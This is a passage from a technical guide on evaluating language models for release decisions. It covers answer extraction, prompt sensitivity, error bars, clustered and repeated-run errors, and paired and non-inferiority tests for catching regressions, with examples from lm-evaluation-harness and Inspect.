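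A second language model can extract the answers instead. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) used a small Qwen model to pull a short answer out of each reply, and repeated part of the analysis with another extractor to check whether the choice mattered. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes asking the tested model for its final answer again after it finishes reasoning. This gave higher scores than handwritten rules and ranked the Qwen3 models roughly by size, as one would expect. Neither result proves that the extracted answers are right, since a faulty extractor could also raise scores. Checking a sample by hand would be better evidence.

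lm-evaluation-harness can apply several filters to one set of replies and report each as a separate row, as its *Filters* guide explains. If a strict and a lenient filter give nearly the same score, extraction probably isn't distorting the result much. If they are far apart, someone should read the replies before anyone uses the score at a release gate.

### Token limits and temperature

A model may reach its token limit before it gives an answer. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of whether models stick to ecologically sound choices, began with tight token limits and could not parse about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models. Using the probabilities of the options instead recovered at most 31% of answers for some models. The researchers then let the models finish reasoning and asked for the choice in a fixed format, which produced usable answers at least 96% of the time.

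More generous limits can still cut off some models more often than others. On *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of difficult science problems, 1.58% of OpenAI o3's replies stopped early, compared with 10.38% of Grok 4's. If the scorer marks such replies wrong, Grok 4 could have scored at most 89.6%, even if every reply it finished was correct.

The harness's defaults can cause the same problem. Unless configured otherwise, the harness stops generation at the string that separates the solved examples, normally a blank line. This can keep a base model from inventing the next question, but it may also cut off a reasoning model after its first paragraph. The sample code for connecting a new API also caps output at 256 tokens if the evaluator sets no limit.

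Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The harness defaults to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Temperature has no effect on log-likelihood tasks because the model generates nothing. For reasoning models, *Thinking Past the Answer* used the settings recommended with each model's release, if there were any. Biderman and colleagues warn that with random sampling, small gains on a benchmark as short as HumanEval may disappear on a rerun. An evaluator can set `repeats` to run each item several times, but by default the harness scores only the first run, according to the *Scoring & Metrics* guide. To average the runs, the evaluator must also set `reduction: mean`.

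### Prompt wording, examples and the chat template

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with several prompts. It also varied whether the harness tokenized the space between "Answer:" and the answer letter together with the letter or as a separate token.

| Prompt | Accuracy, space joined to letter | Accuracy, space separate |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 63.9% | 61.5% |
| Five solved examples | 65.8% | 63.9% |
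| Reasoning before the answer | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| Letters in parentheses | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Options placed before the question | 48.0% | 44.5% |

The same model's score ranged from 44.5% to 70.1%, mostly because of moving the options and letting the model reason. The space makes a smaller difference here, but it can still change a ranking. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct beat Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space separate, but lost by 82.6% to 83.2% with it joined to the letter. The largest effect of the space was just over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. *Mind the Gap* recommends joining the space to the letter, which lm-evaluation-harness does by default.

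The best format also depends on the model. Biderman and colleagues tested older models on ARC, a set of school science questions. On the easy questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% when the harness compared full answers and 26.5% when it compared letters, which is about what guessing would give. On the harder questions, Mixtral 8x7B scored 81.3% with letters and 56.7% with full answers. A developer who tests early checkpoints and the finished model with the letter format may see a sudden jump in scores and mistake it for a gain in science knowledge, when the model has mostly learned to answer with letters.

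Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of it to log-likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less and the models' ranking was more stable. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions, and in 15% to 30% of cases a model chose at least two different answers. Both findings can hold because a model may switch from right to wrong on some questions and from wrong to right on others, leaving its average almost unchanged. The average can therefore be steady enough to compare two models even when the answer to an important question, such as one about a drug dose, changes with the wording.

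The wording of the answer options also affects scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gave four large models alternative wordings of the answers and counted the wording to which each model assigned the highest probability. Doing this only for the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points, so the researchers recommend rewording every option. A benchmark author who words the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones could accidentally create a similar advantage.

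For chat models, the evaluator also has to choose whether to use the model's conversation format, called the chat template. Besides adding speaker markers, applying the template in lm-evaluation-harness presents the solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation and removes the space before the answer, according to the *Chat Templates* guide. Because these changes happen together, comparing runs with and without the template does not show which one caused a difference in scores. *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* lists a missing template among the first things to check when a chat model scores lower than expected.

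### What to record

Biderman and colleagues advise against copying scores from other papers unless the same code produced them. For a release gate, this means running the previous model again with the candidate's configuration instead of taking its score from an old report. Someone else can repeat the measurement only if the developer keeps the following:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
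| Model | The exact checkpoint or API version, the tokeniser and the numerical precision |
| Software | The harness's commit identifier and the versions of the main libraries |
| Task | The full configuration, its version number and the version of the dataset |
| Prompts | The final text of each prompt, including any system instruction and chat template |
| Solved examples | Their number, their source and the random seed that selected them |
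| Generation | Temperature and other sampling settings, the token limit and the stop strings |
| Scoring | The extraction rule or extractor model, the metric's formula and the averaging method |
| Failures | How many replies were cut off, unreadable or refusals, and how the scorer counted each kind |
| Outputs | The raw reply or log-probabilities for every item |

lm-evaluation-harness saves its own commit identifier, details of the computing environment and information about the tokeniser with the results. The *CLI Reference*, its guide to commands, lists the options for much of the rest. `--show_config` displays the full task configuration, and `--log_samples`, together with `--output_path`, saves every input and output. The evaluator should also note any use of `--limit`, which runs only some of the items. It is for trying out a configuration, and its scores are not comparable with those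 of a full run.

A developer should not tune the prompts in the record for its own model and then use them on competitors' models. Biderman and colleagues ask developers to disclose how much work went into the prompts, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better-tuned prompt.

Raw outputs are especially valuable for a model accessed through an API, because the company may later change or withdraw it. Another team can still use the saved outputs to try a different extraction rule, count the replies that stopped early and recalculate the score.

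## Putting an error bar on one benchmark score

Suppose a release candidate answers 410 of a benchmark's 500 items correctly, a score of 82%. On 500 other items of the same kind and difficulty, it might score 80% or 84%. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary between such sets, and an error bar is a range calculated from the standard error.

### What the standard error describes

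The calculation treats the items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this population a "super-population", and Anthropic's short summary of the same work, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls it a "question universe". The model's true accuracy is its average score over the whole population, and the 82% is an estimate of it.

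Benchmark authors rarely draw their items at random from a larger collection, so the population is hypothetical and consists of the items they might have produced by the same methods. A release decision usually concerns the questions users will ask, and the standard error does not account for any difference between those questions and the benchmark's.

### The formula

For n items with scores s₁ to sₙ and a mean of s̄, the standard error of the mean is

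SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) ] / √n.

The part in square brackets is the variance of the item scores, a measure of how far they spread around their mean. If every score is 0 or 1, the formula is almost the same as

SE = √[ s̄(1 − s̄) / n ].

For 410 correct answers out of 500, this gives √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) = 0.0172, or 1.72 percentage points.

By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. A 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 78.6% to 85.4%. The "95%" means that if an evaluator repeated the test many times with new samples of items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

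The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. At a score of 82%, it is 3.8 points with 100 items and 0.86 points with 2,000. For GPT-2's HellaSwag accuracy of 0.2891 in the results table above, the formula gives the listed standard error of 0.0045 with about 10,000 items.

The shorter formula is only for right-or-wrong scores. According to Miller, the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used it for every benchmark, including those that give partial credit. Partial scores tend to lie closer to their mean, so the intervals for those benchmarks were probably too wide. In the extreme case where a model scores exactly 0.8 on each of 500 items, the scores have no spread, but the shorter formula still gives a standard error of 1.79 points.

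### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same quantity by simulation. It uses the observed scores as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them:

1. Draw 500 scores at random from the 500 observed scores, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
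4. Take the standard deviation of all the resample means. This is the bootstrap standard error.

For a 95% interval, the evaluator can take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resample means. This is called a percentile bootstrap.

With 410 correct out of 500, the bootstrap error is also about 1.72 points. It varies slightly between runs because the resampling is random. With 1,000 resamples it is typically within about 0.04 points of that figure, and with 100,000 within about 0.004.

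This Python code computes both errors, along with two other intervals that are useful for small tests:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

scores = np.array([1] * 410 + [0] * 90)
n, right = len(scores), int(scores.sum())

formula_se = scores.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
means = rng.choice(scores, size=(10_000, n)).mean(axis=1)
bootstrap_se = means.std(ddof=1)

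wilson = binomtest(right, n).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
bayesian = beta(1 + right, 1 + n - right).interval(0.95)
```

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for the mean of a large number of scores, although OpenAI Evals uses it for that purpose. It is more useful for metrics that are not simple averages, such as F1, which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses into one number. The bootstrap requires only code that calculates the metric, whereas an error formula has to be derived for the specific metric, as one has been for F1.

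### What lm-evaluation-harness computes

We describe lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect here according to their online documentation as of December 2026. An installed copy, such as EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* package, may differ.

lm-evaluation-harness has a setting called `bootstrap_iters`, with a default of 100,000. It would be natural to assume from the name that the harness bootstraps every standard error, but it doesn't. In the documented code of lm-evaluation-harness, any metric that averages the item scores, including accuracy, gets its error from the formula. The harness bootstraps the errors of other metrics, such as F1, the median, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) and BLEU (which compares a translation with a reference). Raising `bootstrap_iters` therefore has no effect on the error for accuracy.

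Setting the number of bootstrap iterations to 0 turns off every standard error, including those from the formula. An evaluator who does this to avoid a slow bootstrap for one metric might also find "N/A" beside the accuracy. Any positive number keeps the formula's result. "N/A" also appears if there is only one score, as the code in EleutherAI's *lm_eval.scorers* shows.

The bootstrap's standard errors are slightly too small. The developer who wrote the function explains in a comment that, for a mean, the bootstrap is equivalent to dividing by n instead of n − 1 when calculating the variance. The developer considered multiplying the result by √(n/(n − 1)) but could not prove that this would remove the bias for other metrics. For a mean, the standard error is 0.1% too small with 500 items and 2.5% too small with 20, so the bias hardly matters on most benchmarks.

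For a group of subtasks, such as MMLU's 57 subjects, the harness combines the subtasks' standard errors according to the number of items in each subtask. The project's tests, in the file *test utils*, check that the result is within about 0.1 percentage points of the standard error calculated from all the items as one set. In one test case, a model gets 40 of 100, 30 of 60 and 20 of 80 items right. The usual formula for a pooled variance gives a standard error of 3.08 points, compared with 3.13 for the 240 items as one set. The pooled figure is smaller because it leaves out the differences between the subtasks' averages. Leaving them out is reasonable if the list of subjects is fixed and only the questions could have been different.

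Pooling by size matches the harness's default average, which gives larger subtasks more weight, as EleutherAI's *Groups & Benchmarks* describes. An equal-weight average has a different error. In the earlier example of two subjects with 900 and 100 questions, the size-weighted average of 54% has an error of 1.5 points, and the equal-weight average of 70% has an error of 1.7 points. EleutherAI's *Releases* page lists a small change to the pooling formula in early 2024, so an evaluator comparing group errors from before and after the change should recalculate them.

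### What Inspect computes

Inspect lets the evaluator choose the method. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* page describes four functions for the error of a mean, shown here with their results for two tests:

| Function | Method | 410 of 500 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `stderr()` | Formula | 1.72 points | 0 |
| `bootstrap_stderr()` | Bootstrap, 1,000 resamples by default | About 1.72 points | 0 |
| `ci()` | 95% interval from the formula's error | 78.6% to 85.4% | 0% to 0% |
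| `ci_wilson()` | 95% Wilson interval | 78.4% to 85.1% | 0% to 16.1% |

By default, `ci()` replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is slightly larger for small samples. With 500 items the multiplier is 1.965, so the interval is almost the same. The function can also compute a percentile bootstrap interval. For right-or-wrong scores, the documentation recommends `ci_wilson()`.

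It also suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, but if both models answered the same items, comparing their scores item by item detects smaller differences.

### Small tests and extreme scores

A model that fails all 20 tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities scores 0%. The item scores are identical, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. The bootstrap also gives zero, because every resample consists of 20 failures. Taken literally, this would mean that the model can never succeed, but a model with a 10% chance of success on each task would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time.

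Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same fault in real results. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.) They calculated intervals for models' scores on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition. Some of the formula's intervals had no width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. With 20 items, the formula's interval extends above 100% for any score from 17 to 19 correct.

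To measure how often the intervals are wrong, they ran simulations in which they knew each model's true accuracy. They chose 100 accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items and counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. They repeated the experiment five times. With 100 items, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, missing about once in 13 tests instead of once in 20. The bootstrap's intervals also missed too often, even with 10,000 resamples per test.

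The formula works much worse for accuracies near 0% or 100% than its average performance across all accuracies suggests. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the formula's interval on a 100-item test contains that value about 94% of the time. If the true accuracy is 98%, the interval contains it only about 87% of the time. A model with 98% accuracy answers all 100 items correctly in 13% of tests, and the interval then has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests often produce scores in this range.

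**Wilson intervals.** The ordinary interval uses the observed score to estimate how much scores vary. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true accuracy θ that is compatible with the observed score. It counts θ as compatible if the score is within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated from θ itself. For 0 of 20, the upper limit is the value at which

θ = 1.96 × √[ θ(1 − θ) / 20 ].

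Squaring both sides and solving gives θ = 3.84 / (20 + 3.84), or 16.1%. For any observed score p out of n items, with z = 1.96, the interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

**Bayesian intervals.** A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how probable the evaluator considers each possible accuracy before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After r correct answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + n − r. For 0 correct answers out of 20, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.1% to 16.1%, which excludes the most probable value, zero. An evaluator can instead take the most probable values that together make up 95% of the distribution, which gives a range from 0% to 13.3%. Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian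 interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, provided that the prior is reasonable.

Both methods performed well in the simulations. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For a score of 0 out of 20, its upper limit is 16.8%.

The Bayesian method's result depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating models that were mostly good or mostly bad, while keeping a prior that treated all accuracies as equally likely. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the formula's and often did better, especially on small tests.

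Miller recommends the formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it is usually adequate when a test has many independent items. They disagree about which method should be the default. Miller prefers the formula because it is simple and extends easily to other problems. Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance how many items are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to apply. For a right-or-wrong benchmark with independent items, their argument is stronger. With 410 correct out of 500, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both run from 78.4% to 85.1%, within 0.3 points of the formula's at each end, so the evaluator loses nothing by using them on larger tests too.

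Small tests are common because good items can be expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to produce. A large benchmark can also become several small ones when the developer reports each category separately. A 500-item safety test with ten equal categories has only 50 items in each. If a model has no failures in one category, Wilson's upper limit on its true failure rate in that category is still 7.1%. Getting that limit below 1% takes 381 items without a failure.

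The bootstrap also works poorly on small samples for the metrics where lm-evaluation-harness uses it. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow. Their Bayesian alternative starts with the numbers of correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections, simulates thousands of plausible sets of rates for these outcomes, and calculates F1 from each set. The interval is the middle 95% of those F1 values.

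### Items that come in groups

All the methods so far assume that the items are independent. But in a reading test, questions may share a passage, and a model that misunderstands it will probably get several of them wrong. Ten questions on one passage therefore provide less information than ten on different passages.

A clustered standard error allows for this. For each cluster c, such as a passage, add up the differences between its item scores and the overall mean, and call the total D_c. With C clusters and n items,

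clustered SE = √( D₁² + D₂² + … + D_C² ) / n.

Miller's version of the formula starts with the square of the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster, which gives almost exactly the same result. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the added terms are positive and the standard error grows, but if the scores are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel out.

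Suppose the 500 items consist of 50 passages with ten questions each. The model gets all ten right on 30 passages, eight right on ten passages and three right on the other ten, for a total of 410. At 82%, the expected number is 8.2 per passage, so the values of D_c are 1.8, −0.2 and −5.2. The clustered error is

√( 30 × 1.8² + 10 × 0.2² + 10 × 5.2² ) / 500 = 0.038.

This is 3.8 points, more than twice the ordinary error, and it widens the 95% interval to 74.5–89.5%. If the model instead got every question right on 41 passages and every question wrong on the other nine, the error would be 5.4 points, the same as for 50 independent questions, because each passage would provide only one piece of information.

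Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column shows how many independent items would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of items by the square of the ratio of clustered to ordinary error.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Equivalent independent items |
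|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | About 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | About 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many items as RACE-H but measures a model's score less precisely. The Llama 3 report did not account for clusters, so Miller concludes that its confidence intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow.

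In Inspect, the evaluator records which passage each item belongs to and sets `stderr(cluster="passage")`. The `ci()` and `ci_wilson()` functions accept the same option. The documented error functions in lm-evaluation-harness receive only a list of scores, with no information about clusters, so the evaluator must calculate a clustered standard error from the saved outputs. With the bootstrap, the evaluator resamples whole passages, keeping each passage's questions together.

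Clustered errors are also unreliable on small tests. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from the clustered formula contained the true accuracy too rarely when there was little data. Only a Bayesian method designed for clusters produced intervals that contained it at the intended rate at every size they tested. This method assumes that each passage has its own accuracy, which varies around the model's overall accuracy. It tries thousands of combinations of overall accuracy and variation between passages, and gives more weight to those that make the observed results more probable.

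### Repeated runs and temperature

When a model samples its answers at random, it may get an item right in one run and wrong in the next. Miller separates the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within items) / n.

Scores vary between items because some items are harder than others, and within an item because the model's answers change from run to run. Running each item K times and averaging the results divides the within-item variance by K but does not change the between-item variance.

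In Miller's example, the model's chance of getting an item right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance within items is 1/6. For a benchmark of 500 items, this gives:

| Runs per item | Reduction in variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.24 points |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.83 points |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.58 points |
| 6 | 5/9 | 1.49 points |
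| No limit | 2/3 | 1.29 points |

Running the same 500 items four times takes 2,000 answers and reduces the error to 1.58 points. A single run of 1,000 items has the same error with half as many answers, so adding new items is a better use of the budget if the evaluator can get them.

The evaluator should average each item's scores across runs before calculating the standard error. Treating ten runs of 500 items as 5,000 independent scores would give an error of 0.71 points in this example, half the correct figure of 1.41. By default, Inspect averages repeated runs, so its `stderr()` avoids this mistake unless the evaluator turns averaging off. Agentic runs need more care because they can vary for reasons besides sampling.

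For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can eliminate the within-item variance by recording the probability the model gives to the correct letter instead of a 0 or 1. In the same example, this reduces the error to 1.29 points without repeated runs. The resulting score estimates how often the model would be right if it sampled its answers, which can differ from how often its most probable answer is right.

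Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce the error. At that setting, the model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose each item in the example is a true-or-false question. The model then always gets an item right if its chance of answering correctly was above one half, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The variance within items disappears, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is the same as before, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

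Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, the model averages 66.7% when it samples and 75% at temperature zero. The evaluator should therefore use the temperature at which people will use the model, even if that widens the error bar.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

A standard error measures variation between samples of items, and between runs if the model's answers vary. A fault that affects every sample in the same way does not increase the standard error, so adding more items narrows the interval around a score that is still wrong.

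GPT-2's two HellaSwag scores show how large such effects can be. They differ only in the scoring rule, but the `acc` interval runs from 28.0% to 29.8% and the `acc_norm` interval from 30.2% to 32.0%. The intervals don't overlap because neither includes uncertainty from the choice of scoring rule. Changing the prompt can shift a score far more, as in the earlier tests of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

The interval also doesn't account for wrong answer keys, test questions that were in the training data, filters that fail to extract correct answers, or poor elicitation. A Wilson interval for the success rate on a dangerous task applies only to the prompts the evaluator used.

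Server faults can also lower a score, as in the NVIDIA study described earlier. If refused requests reduced a model's score to zero on a 500-task benchmark, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would be only 0.8%, however well the model would do on a clean rerun.

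## Testing whether a candidate is worse than the model it replaces

Suppose a developer's current model answers 820 of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly, and the candidate to replace it answers 800 of the same items correctly. The 95% intervals for the two scores run from 79.6% to 84.4% and from 77.5% to 82.5%. They overlap a good deal, so the drop of 2 percentage points might look like chance. But the intervals leave out something the developer knows, which is how both models did on each item:

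| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 140 |

The models agree on 900 items. Of the other 100, the candidate got 60 wrong that the old model got right, and 40 right that the old model got wrong.

### The paired standard error

If the models had answered different sets of items, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

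unpaired SE = √(SE_old² + SE_new²) = √(1.21² + 1.26²) = 1.75 points.

The 95% interval for the change would then run from −5.4 to +1.4 points. It is this wide partly because it allows for the possibility that one model received easier items. That can't happen when both models answer the same items, so the unpaired formula overstates the uncertainty.

The paired method starts with the difference on each item, dᵢ, which is the candidate's score minus the old model's. It is −1 on 60 items, +1 on 40 and 0 on 900, so the mean is −0.02. The evaluator then applies the usual formula for the standard error of a mean to these differences. Since −1 and +1 both have a square of 1, their variance is the share of items on which the models disagree, minus the square of the mean:

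variance = (60 + 40)/1,000 − 0.02² = 0.0996

paired SE = √(0.0996 / 1,000) = 0.00998, or 1.00 points.

The 95% interval now runs from −4.0 to −0.04 points and just excludes zero. An unpaired comparison would need about three times as many items for the same precision.

The two methods differ by a covariance, which measures how far the models succeed and fail on the same items:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old) = 0.1600 + 0.1476 − 2 × 0.1040 = 0.0996.

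The two models usually get many of the same questions wrong, so analysing the difference in their scores on each question makes the comparison more precise. Miller calls this improvement "free" because the evaluator already has the data. If several questions share a passage, the clustered formula from the previous section also works on the differences.

A developer who has only a competitor's published average can't calculate a paired error, but can estimate it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses more than 100,000 pairs of models to show that the paired error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In the example, this rule of thumb would give about 1.2 points, a little more than the actual paired error.

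### Testing the disagreements

Right-or-wrong scores also allow an exact test that uses only the 100 items on which the models disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test's p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad under that assumption, which is 2.8% for 60 or more losses out of 100. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this one-sided version of McNemar's test for finding regressions and provides code that runs it on lm-evaluation-harness results.

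A two-sided exact test, which looks for a change in either direction, gives a p-value of 5.7%. The drop is therefore significant at the 5% level by the paired interval and the one-sided test, but not by the two-sided test. A developer who picks the test after seeing the results can get either answer, so developers should specify the release gate's test beforehand.

Some answers change even when the model stays the same. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B a second time with the same command, 1.3% of its item scores changed. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Of two compressed versions they compared with the original, one changed 8.7% of the scores and was 0.04 points better overall, while the other changed 9.0% and was 0.79 points worse. A developer could not have identified the damaged version from the number of changed scores alone.

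As with reworded questions, the average score can stay the same even when individual answers change. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on one benchmark. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different items right.

### How many items the comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real drop of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed drop has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. It will do so 80% of the time if the true drop is another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for the number of items gives

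n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²,

where δ is the true drop. For a 2-point drop and the variance in the example, n is 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.02², or about 1,950 items. The unpaired variance would require about 6,000.

With 1,000 items, the test in the example has a 52% chance of detecting a true 2-point drop. The drop must be at least 2.8 points for that chance to reach 80%. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point drop requires about 7,800 items.

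This Python code reproduces the main results:

```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import binomtest, norm

n, lost, gained = 1000, 60, 40
change = (gained - lost) / n
variance = (lost + gained) / n - change**2
se = sqrt(variance / n)

interval = (change - 1.96 * se, change + 1.96 * se)
p_drop = binomtest(lost, lost + gained, alternative="greater").pvalue
items = (norm.ppf(0.975) + norm.ppf(0.80))**2 * variance / 0.02**2
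```

Before the test, the developer has to estimate how often the models will disagree, and can do so by comparing two earlier versions of the model. A benchmark's difficulty doesn't reliably predict this rate. In Singh's data, the median disagreement rate was 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, the harder benchmark, so GPQA needed about a third as many items. Those figures come from compressed copies, and a candidate with new training may disagree with its predecessor more often.

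Miller advises giving new benchmarks at least 1,000 items, citing an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The 969 is a mistake, because the formula gives 727 with the correlation of 0.5 that the example assumes between the models' scores. But 1,000 items is still too few to reliably detect a 2-point drop in a case like the one above.

If no more items are available, averaging repeated runs can help, especially in a paired comparison. Pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty, so the remaining variation often comes mostly from randomness in the models' answers, which averaging reduces. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 items, an unpaired comparison of typical models can establish only differences of at least about 11 points. Pairing lowers this minimum to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

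### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

A developer might decide to pass any candidate whose score doesn't drop significantly. Under this rule, a worse candidate is more likely to pass if the test is less precise. Suppose the developer in the example had used only 100 items, and the candidate had wrongly answered six that the old model got right and correctly answered four that the old model got wrong. The drop would still be 2 points, but the interval would run from −8.2 to +4.2, so the candidate would pass even though the data would be compatible with a loss of 8 points.

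In a non-inferiority test, the developer first sets a margin, the largest drop in performance it is willing to accept. The test assumes that the candidate is, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) puts it, "unacceptably worse", and the candidate passes only if the data contradict this. In practice, the whole 95% interval for the difference in performance (candidate minus current model) has to lie above the negative margin. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

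With a margin of 2 points, the two rules can disagree in both directions:

| Items | Lost | Gained | Change | 95% interval | No significant drop? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | −2.0 | −4.0 to −0.04 | Fails | Fails |
| 100 | 6 | 4 | −2.0 | −8.2 to +4.2 | Passes | Fails |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −1.96 to +1.96 | Passes | Passes |
| 10,000 | 540 | 460 | −0.8 | −1.4 to −0.2 | Fails | Passes |

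In the last row the candidate is almost certainly worse, but by less than the developer said it would accept.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both rules for a candidate tested on 32 categories with 512 items each. In one category, the candidate had dropped by 2.2 points, against a margin of 2. A rule that blocked only statistically detectable harm released it in 99.7% of trials, and a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. Most of those releases would have done little damage, because the drop exceeded the margin by only 0.2 points. But the first rule can also release a much worse model. In another of their calculations, with a true drop of 20 points, a margin of 5 and a standard error of 10, it releases the model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

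**Choosing the margin.** The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much a drop would harm users. Otherwise a developer who sees an interval ending at −4.0 can decide that a 5-point drop is acceptable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, fixed a margin of 2 points in advance and advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

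Losses within the margin can also add up across releases. Five releases that each lose slightly less than 2 points could leave users with a model almost 10 points worse than the one they started with. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or limiting the total loss across the series.

A non-inferiority test with too few items often rejects good candidates. If the candidate is exactly as good as the old model and they disagree on 10% of items, the candidate passes a test with 1,000 items and a 2-point margin only 52% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,960 items. If the candidate is truly 1 point worse, and so still acceptable, reaching 80% takes about 7,800 items, because only 1 point separates the true drop from the margin.

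In Singh's tables, the median number of items needed for a 2-point margin is 1,855 with pairing and 7,722 without. Singh says these numbers give 80% power in an equivalence test, which must also rule out an improvement of more than 2 points, but the formula gives that test a power of about 60%. The figures are correct for a non-inferiority test at the one-sided 5% level, which is the relevant test for a regression gate.

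When a candidate fails, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the old model and using new data for the next attempt. They also warn against using the gate's test items to choose the candidate. In a simulation with 100 candidates that were all slightly too bad to release, releasing any that passed an ordinary test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. A developer can avoid this by using development items to choose one checkpoint, then testing it once on items held back for the gate.

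### Testing many benchmarks at once

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. With 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Corrections for multiple comparisons lower this chance by requiring stronger evidence from each benchmark.

The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result on any one of the 20 benchmarks is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0025. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a method that can detect more while still keeping the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large.

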